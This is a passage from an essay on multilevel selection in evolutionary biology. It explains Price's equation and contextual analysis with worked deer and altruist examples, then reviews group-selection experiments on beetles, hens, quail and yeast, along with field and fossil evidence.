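Campbell's argument about termite jaws assumes that selection among whole groups can change what their members are like. Biologists have tested this assumption by choosing which groups may reproduce and examining the animals born several generations later. By contrast, researchers who changed the state of a swarm or a group of monkeys recorded what its members did within seconds or weeks.

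Many biologists have doubted this, and much of the argument has been about altruism, which in biology means behaviour that lowers an animal's fitness (its expected number of offspring) and raises the fitness of others. Selection among individuals should remove altruism, but Darwin suggested that groups with many altruists might do better than groups with few. In 1966 the biologist George Williams replied that features which benefit a group are often side effects of selection among individuals. Okasha (2012), in *Emergence, hierarchy and top-down causation in evolutionary biology*, discusses Williams's example of a herd of fast deer. The herd is fast on average only because individual deer that ran fast were better at escaping predators.

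### Dividing evolutionary change between two levels

In the early 1970s, George Price found a way to divide evolutionary change into a part for each level. For herds of equal size, the change in the overall share of fast deer is

Δ*p̄* = Cov(*W*, *p*) + E(*W*Δ*p*).

Here *p* is the share of fast deer in a herd, Δ*p* is the change in that share, and *W* is the herd's average number of offspring per deer divided by the population's average. The covariance, Cov, is positive if herds with a larger share of fast deer tend to leave more offspring per deer. E is the average over the herds. *The Price Equation Program* interprets the covariance as selection between groups and the other term as selection within them.

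Suppose there are two herds of 100 deer each, one with 80 fast deer and the other with 20. Every fast deer leaves 3 fast offspring and every slow deer leaves 1 slow offspring, whichever herd it lives in.

| Herd | Fast before | Offspring of fast deer | Offspring of slow deer | Fast after | *W* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 80% | 240 | 20 | 92.3% | 1.3 |
| Second | 20% | 60 | 80 | 42.9% | 0.7 |
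| Both | 50% | 300 | 100 | 75% | 1 |

The overall share of fast deer rises by 0.25, the sum of a covariance and an average. The first herd is 0.3 above average in both its share of fast deer and its *W*, and the second is 0.3 below average in both, so the covariance is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. The share rises by 0.123 within the first herd and by 0.229 within the second. Multiplying each rise by the herd's *W* gives 0.16 for both herds, so the average is also 0.16.

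Moving a deer to the other herd would not change how many offspring it left. The usual interpretation is therefore wrong to attribute 0.09 of the 0.25, more than a third of the change, to selection between herds, although the arithmetic is correct. Okasha calls the 0.09 a cross-level by-product, meaning that selection among individuals has produced a correlation between a trait of the groups and the groups' fitness.

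Elliott Sober described a more extreme case, in which fitness depends only on an individual's own height and everyone in a group is equally tall. Bourrat (2024) points out in *Independence and the Levels of Selection* that Price's formula then assigns all the selection to the groups.

### The same individual in a different group

In 1987 Lorraine Heisler and John Damuth proposed a solution called contextual analysis, which they borrowed from the social sciences. Okasha (2004), in *Multi-Level Selection, Covariance and Contextual Analysis*, explains that it treats the character of a group as a further trait of each member. A deer is fast or slow, and it also has the trait of living in a herd in which 80% of the deer are fast. We then find the values of *a*, *b*₁ and *b*₂ that best fit the equation

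*w* = *a* + *b*₁*z* + *b*₂*Z*,

where *w* is an individual's number of offspring, *z* is its own trait (1 if it is fast, 0 if it is slow) and *Z* is the share of fast deer in its herd. The coefficient *b*₂ estimates how an individual's fitness would differ in another group if its own trait stayed the same. The overall change in the share of fast deer is

[*b*₁Var(*z*) + *b*₂Var(*Z*)] / *w̄*,

where Var is the variance and *w̄* is the average number of offspring.

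For the deer, *w* = 1 + 2*z* + 0*Z*, so the herd contributes nothing to the change. The variance of *z* is 0.25 and the average deer leaves 2 offspring, so selection on individuals accounts for 2 × 0.25 / 2 = 0.25, which is the whole change.

Now suppose that the same two groups contain altruists and selfish individuals in place of fast and slow deer, and that

*w* = 2 − 0.5*z* + 2*Z*.

Being an altruist costs an individual half an offspring, but everyone does better in a group with more altruists.

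| Group | Offspring per altruist | Offspring per selfish member | Altruists before | Altruists after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3.1 | 3.6 | 80% | 77.5% |
| Second | 1.9 | 2.4 | 20% | 16.5% |
| Both | 2.86 | 2.64 | 50% | 52% |

The share of altruists falls within both groups but rises by 0.02 overall, because most altruists live in the group that leaves more offspring. Contextual analysis gives −0.045 for selection on individuals and +0.065 for selection on groups. Price's formula gives −0.029 within groups and +0.049 between them. The amounts differ, but under both methods group selection favours altruism and individual selection opposes it.

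The altruists' gain would not last if the two groups stayed separate, because selfish members would eventually take over each of them. New groups have to keep forming in a way that puts altruists mostly with other altruists. In this example, altruism spreads if 2 × Var(*Z*) is greater than 0.5 × Var(*z*), so more than a quarter of the total variance must lie between groups. The share here is 0.09/0.25, or 36%.

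This is closely related to Hamilton's rule, under which helping evolves if the relatedness between helper and recipient is greater than the cost divided by the benefit. Goodnight (2005), in *Multilevel selection*, argues that relatedness in this rule more generally represents the share of variance that lies between groups. Living with relatives increases that share, and shared culture or behaviour that enforces conformity can too.

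*Price's equation made clear* goes further, arguing that kin selection and group selection are two ways of describing the same process and that decades of debate about them were largely over nothing. Most of the literature is more cautious. Martins and Nomura (2026), in *Beyond formal equivalence*, reviewed 94 studies, of which 68 discussed whether such descriptions are equivalent. Twelve accepted the equivalence without qualification, three rejected it, and 53 took a position in between, such as accepting that the mathematics is equivalent but not the explanations. This count doesn't settle the question, but the deer give a good reason for caution. Price's formula is equally correct for the deer and the altruists, although only the altruists' fitness depends on the other members of their group.

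Contextual analysis can attribute change to group selection even when all groups are equally fit. In one of Okasha's examples, 50 organisms, some large and some small, live in five groups of ten, and each group leaves exactly 20 offspring. Large organisms take more than their share of a group's resources, so any organism does better among small companions. The share of small organisms falls from 0.50 to 0.29. Price's formula attributes none of this change to selection between groups, because the groups are equally fit. Contextual analysis divides it into −0.35 from selection on individuals and +0.14 from selection on groups.

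Okasha nevertheless preferred contextual analysis in that paper, though in *Multilevel Selection and the Partitioning of Covariance* (2004) he concluded that none of three rival methods was fully satisfactory. However we define group selection, *b*₂ is the better guide to whether a group affects its members. But it is still a statistical estimate, and it could be positive even if altruists helped nobody, for example if groups with more altruists also happened to have more food.

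### Whether the trait of a group has to be emergent

The palaeontologist Elisabeth Vrba separated real group selection from by-products in another way. In *Individuals, hierarchies and processes*, Vrba and Eldredge (1984) distinguish aggregate characters, which are statistics of the parts, from emergent characters, which arise from how the parts are organised. A herd's average speed is aggregate, while the division of labour in an ant colony is arguably emergent. Under what Okasha calls the emergent-property requirement, selection at the higher level is genuine only if it acts on emergent characters.

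Okasha objects that it is hard to say which characters are emergent, and that nobody has explained why only those could affect a group's fitness. The share of altruists in a group also seems to be a counterexample. It is as simple a statistic as the average speed of a herd, but it affects how many offspring each member leaves. Researchers don't have to choose between the two kinds of character in advance. *Multilevel selection on individual and group social behaviour in the wild*, which covers 19 years of observations, applied contextual analysis to emergent features of social groups instead of averages of their members' traits.

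A more radical argument, which Okasha calls the supervenience argument, implies that group selection never happens. A group's traits and its fitness both depend on the traits of its members. If a group trait is correlated with group fitness, it must be because the members' traits affect one another. The group trait itself then has no effect, as in Kim's argument about emergent properties.

He replies that even if the argument is sound, it shows only that some lower-level process explains the group's success. Biologists want to know whether lower-level *selection* explains it. In the deer example it does, because fast deer leave more offspring than slow ones in both herds. But when an ant colony thrives because its workers divide up the digging and the care of larvae, the reason isn't that good diggers have more offspring than bad ones, since workers hardly ever breed. The colony's success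 is therefore not a by-product of selection among the ants, even though it depends entirely on what they do.

This is a good answer to anyone who uses the supervenience argument to reject group selection in biology. It does not refute the argument itself, as Okasha acknowledges. He thinks the biologists' question only looks like Kim's.

Bourrat thinks the reply fails because fitness means long-term success, and most groups cannot grow beyond a certain size. In the long run, a type of individual can therefore become common only if groups containing it become common, so a group's fitness cannot vary independently of its members' fitness. Bourrat allows that species may be an exception, because nothing limits how many members a species can have.

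Bourrat is right that the two kinds of success are tied together. The first group of altruists has an average fitness of 3.2 because that is the average of its members' fitnesses. But each member's fitness depends partly on who else is in the group.

Bourrat also proposes a test: we should be able to change the strength of selection at one level without changing it at the other. Price's formula and contextual analysis both fail it. In an example with two groups of two, Bourrat changes one member's trait but not its number of offspring. With Price's formula, this lowers the strength of selection within that member's group from 0.5 to 0.25 and raises the strength between groups from 0.5 to 1. The test seems too strict, because changing the trait while holding the offspring fixed breaks the rule that connected them. We can change the rule instead. If the altruists' help were worth 3 offspring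 instead of 2, *b*₂ would rise from 2 to 3, while being an altruist would still reduce a member's own offspring by 0.5.

### Flour beetles

In the 1970s Michael Wade tested group selection on flour beetles. He founded each population with 16 adults and counted the adults 37 days later. In one treatment he used the largest populations to found the next set, and in another he used the smallest. He did not choose among the beetles within a population. After nine rounds, the populations averaged 178 beetles in the first treatment and 20 in the second, according to *The Effect of Conflicting Pressures on the Evolution of Division of Labor*.

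Goodnight's review lists a dozen sets of laboratory studies like this one, on organisms from microbes to chickens, and all of them found a significant response to group selection. The responses were generally larger than biologists had expected from the classic models. One reason is that many of those models mixed all the survivors together before forming new groups, while Wade kept each successful population's descendants together. Another is that the models usually assumed each gene has a fixed effect, which simply adds to the effects of other genes.

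Goodnight tested the importance of interactions by keeping two species of flour beetle together and selecting whole communities. He selected some lines for a large or small population of one species, and others for high or low emigration by one species. All these traits responded to selection. When he separated the species, the differences between the selected lines disappeared. When he put each species with an unselected stock of the other, the differences in emigration came back but those in population size did not. The differences in population size therefore depended on each species living with the beetles it had evolved with.

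This is strong evidence that selection among communities can act on genetic differences that have effects only when certain other organisms are present. Goodnight points out that selection on individuals could not have acted on this interaction between species.

### Hens and quail

Group selection matters to poultry breeders because hens in crowded cages often peck and sometimes kill one another, and a hen that lays many eggs may do so at the expense of her cage mates. *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages* (Muir, 1996) describes an experiment that began with White Leghorns in 1982. The daughters of each father shared a cage, and Muir kept or rejected each family as a group.

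| Selected hens in shared cages | Generation 2 | Generation 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths in a year | 68% | 8.8% |
| Average days survived | 169 | 348 |
| Eggs per hen per day | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| Eggs per hen housed | 91 | 237 |

By the sixth generation, the selected hens in shared cages died at about the same rate as unselected hens in individual cages, which was 9.1%. Eggs per hen rose by a factor of 2.6, mostly because the hens lived longer. Survival roughly doubled, while the rate of laying rose by about a third.

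Muir did not keep unselected hens in shared cages for comparison, so better conditions could in principle explain part of the improvement. But *Multilevel Selection with Kin and Non-Kin Groups, Experimental Results with Japanese Quail* (Muir, Bijma and Schinckel, 2013) reports that selecting hens individually, starting from the same stock, produced hens that survived less well than before, pecked at each other's feathers and laid fewer eggs.

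The hens in each cage were half-sisters or closer. Muir and colleagues used quail, which also fight and eat one another, to investigate how much depends on kinship. They raised the birds in cages of 16. In one line all the birds in a cage had the same father, and in the other no two did. In both lines they bred from the birds with the best estimated genes for weight at 43 days, based on each bird's own weight and its relatives' weights. They counted any bird that died as weighing nothing.

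Weight increased by 1.30 grams per round of selection in the cages of relatives and by 0.13 grams in the mixed cages. Mortality was 6.6% among relatives and 8.5% in the mixed cages. When relatives lived together, a family of aggressive birds had low weights and lost its place in the breeding programme. In mixed cages, an aggressive bird mostly lowered the scores of other families.

Estimates of the birds' genetic differences help explain why this matters so much. The variance in how a quail's genes affect its own weight was 24.6, while the variance in how they affect any one cage mate's weight was only 1.04. But each quail has 15 cage mates. With the estimated covariance of −1.2 between the two kinds of effect, the variance in a quail's total effect on everyone's weight is

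24.6 + 2 × 15 × (−1.2) + 15² × 1.04 = 222.6.

This is nine times the variance in the effect on a bird's own weight, so most of the genetic variation that breeders could use was in how the birds affected one another.

### Yeast that became multicellular

William Ratcliff, Michael Travisano and colleagues tested whether selection could turn groups of cells into something more like an organism. They grew ten populations of single-celled baker's yeast in liquid, and every day they transferred only the yeast that sank fastest. They reported in 2012 that snowflake-shaped clusters of cells had taken over all ten populations within 60 days.

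A snowflake forms because new cells stay attached to the cells that produced them. These clusters reproduce when a branch breaks off and grows into a new snowflake. Each new cluster descends from very few cells, so its cells are almost identical genetically. Nearly all the genetic variation is therefore between clusters, and selection within them has little to act on.

The researchers continued the experiment with new populations. In 2023 Ozan Bozdag, Ratcliff and colleagues described the results after 600 daily rounds, or about 3,000 generations. In the five populations that could not use oxygen, the clusters had become about 20,000 times larger and were visible to the naked eye. Their cells had grown longer and their branches had tangled together, which made the clusters about 10,000 times tougher. Clusters that could use oxygen stayed much smaller, probably because oxygen reaches only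 the outer cells, so larger clusters grow more slowly.

By 2025 the experiment had passed 1,000 days, and Kai Tong and colleagues reported that the yeast had doubled its chromosomes within the first 50 days and kept the extra chromosomes ever since. Yeast with doubled chromosomes usually loses the extra ones in the laboratory. The researchers think this yeast kept them because they make the cells larger and longer, which makes the clusters larger too. If so, selection for clusters that sank quickly determined how many chromosomes each cell had.

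Ordinary physics explains the sinking. At this scale, a ball's sinking speed increases with the square of its radius. A solid ball of 100 cells has a radius about 4.6 times that of one cell, so it sinks about 22 times as fast. A snowflake has gaps and sinks more slowly than a solid ball, but the same physics applies. A cell survived the daily transfer because of the cluster it belonged to, and the cluster sank because of the weight and arrangement of its cells.

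### Plants and insect colonies in the wild

In all these experiments, people decided which groups would reproduce. Natural groups often lack clear boundaries, and nobody controls how they differ. Goodnight describes a field study of jewelweed, a woodland plant, in which Lori Stevens and colleagues found that only neighbours within about 25 centimetres had much effect on a plant, so they treated these neighbours as its group. Larger plants produced more of the closed flowers that pollinate themselves, while plants with larger neighbours produced fewer. The two effects were about equal and opposite, as in Okasha's example of groups that all leave the same number of offspring. The neighbours had no detectable effect on the number of open flowers.

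The jewelweed study measured selection within a single generation but did not show that the population evolved as a result. Goodnight wrote in 2005 that nobody had yet tested this in nature. Researchers studying the mating success of aggressive males have adopted contextual analysis for the same reason as the botanists. *The Group-Level Consequences of Sexual Conflict in Multigroup Populations* counts a group effect only if the average aggression in a male's pool helps predict his success once his own aggression is known.

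Insect colonies are more promising because they have clear boundaries and produce new colonies. Deborah Gordon has followed a population of red harvester ants in Arizona since the 1980s. The ants lose water when they forage in dry air but get water from the seeds they collect. In 2013 Gordon reported that colonies that foraged less on dry days tended to have more daughter colonies. Daughter colonies also tended to cut back on the same days as their parent colonies.

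A forager is more likely to leave the nest if she often meets ants returning with food, so colonies may differ in how strongly their ants respond to these meetings. Foragers do not breed, so the colony's restraint is unlikely to be a by-product of selection among them. But the evidence is observational, and successful colonies may have differed in other ways, such as having better nest sites.

Seeley found in the 1970s that only about a quarter of new wild honeybee colonies in New York State survived their first year, compared with more than three quarters of established ones. A swarm that chooses a small or draughty cavity is less likely to survive. This makes it plausible that selection among colonies shaped how scouts choose nest sites, though we would also need to know that the differences between scouts' habits were heritable.

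Selection within colonies can work against selection between them. Workers of South Africa's Cape honeybee can produce daughters without mating. After beekeepers moved some of these bees north around 1990, the descendants of a single worker began to invade the colonies of another subspecies. They lay eggs instead of working, and the colony dies, but by then some of the invaders have moved to another colony. They have lasted for decades only because they keep finding new colonies, which fits Bourrat's point that a type cannot spread indefinitely while the groups it lives in disappear.

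### Selection among species

Species also multiply and die out, and some do so more often than others. Vrba and Eldredge call this difference sorting, and reserve the term selection for one of its possible causes. They point out that processes at a lower level may cause sorting among species. Vrba's best-known example is African antelopes. Over the past several million years, the group that includes the wildebeest has produced many species and lost many, while the impala's lineage has hardly divided. Vrba argues that wildebeest and their relatives are choosier about food and habitat, so a change in climate is more likely to split or destroy their populations. The difference in the number of species would then be a by-product of how individual antelopes live.

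Fossil snails and clams provide a stronger case for selection among species. David Jablonski found that late Cretaceous species with wide geographic ranges tended to last longer, and that closely related species tended to have ranges of similar size. A single snail has no geographic range in this sense, but its larvae either drift with the currents or stay nearby, and drifting larvae help a species spread. Wide ranges might therefore be a by-product of larvae that survive well for other reasons.

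In 2006 Jablonski and Gene Hunt examined this possibility with a method much like contextual analysis. Once they had taken a species' range into account, its type of larva added little to their prediction of how long the species lasted. Larval type seems to matter mainly because it affects the range. This is reasonable evidence that the range itself makes a difference, perhaps because a local disaster cannot kill off a widespread species. The evidence is not experimental, because no one can change the range of a fossil species.

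In the nightshade family, selection among individual plants may conflict with selection among species. Many nightshades cannot fertilise themselves, but lineages often lose this barrier, which suggests that selection on individual plants favours losing it. In 2010 Emma Goldberg and colleagues estimated that species with the barrier multiply faster, after allowing for extinctions, and concluded that selection among species has preserved it. Goldberg and Daniel Rabosky later showed that the statistical method used in that study often produces a link between a trait and the number of species even when the trait has no effect on that number. The nightshade result may still be correct, but it is weaker evidence than it first appeared.

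### What a group effect consists of

If *b*₂ is not zero because the group really affects its members, then the group has difference-making influence. The same altruist leaves 3.1 offspring in the first group and 1.9 in the second. But this compares the group with one member, not with all of them together. In a group of ten, we can rewrite the altruists' equation as

*w*ᵢ = 2 − 0.5*z*ᵢ + 0.2(*z*₁ + *z*₂ + … + *z*₁₀).

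Each altruist gives every member of the group, including itself, 0.2 more offspring, and *Z* no longer appears. Someone who knew the traits of all ten members would learn nothing more about their fitness from the share of altruists.

Describing Goodnight's beetles would require a more complicated equation, because the effects of their genes did not simply add up. The equation would have to include which beetles lived together and how each kind affected the others. But these relations are also part of the complete state of the beetles.

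The experiments provide better evidence of historical influence than Campbell's termites do, because nobody observed the termites' jaws evolving. A hen from Muir's sixth generation leaves her cage mates alone partly because earlier families whose members killed one another had fewer descendants. Selecting hens one by one had the opposite result, so it is hard to attribute her behaviour to six generations of breeding for eggs in general.

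None of this requires a hen, a beetle or a yeast cell to behave differently from how its genes, condition and surroundings would make it behave under the ordinary laws. In the quail experiment, the response to selection did not differ significantly from what the theory predicted. That is good evidence for the theory of how birds affect one another, but it is little help in deciding whether a cage of quail has extra influence in the strong sense. Muir and colleagues estimated the genetic effects from quail living in groups, so any special law for groups would already have affected their estimates.
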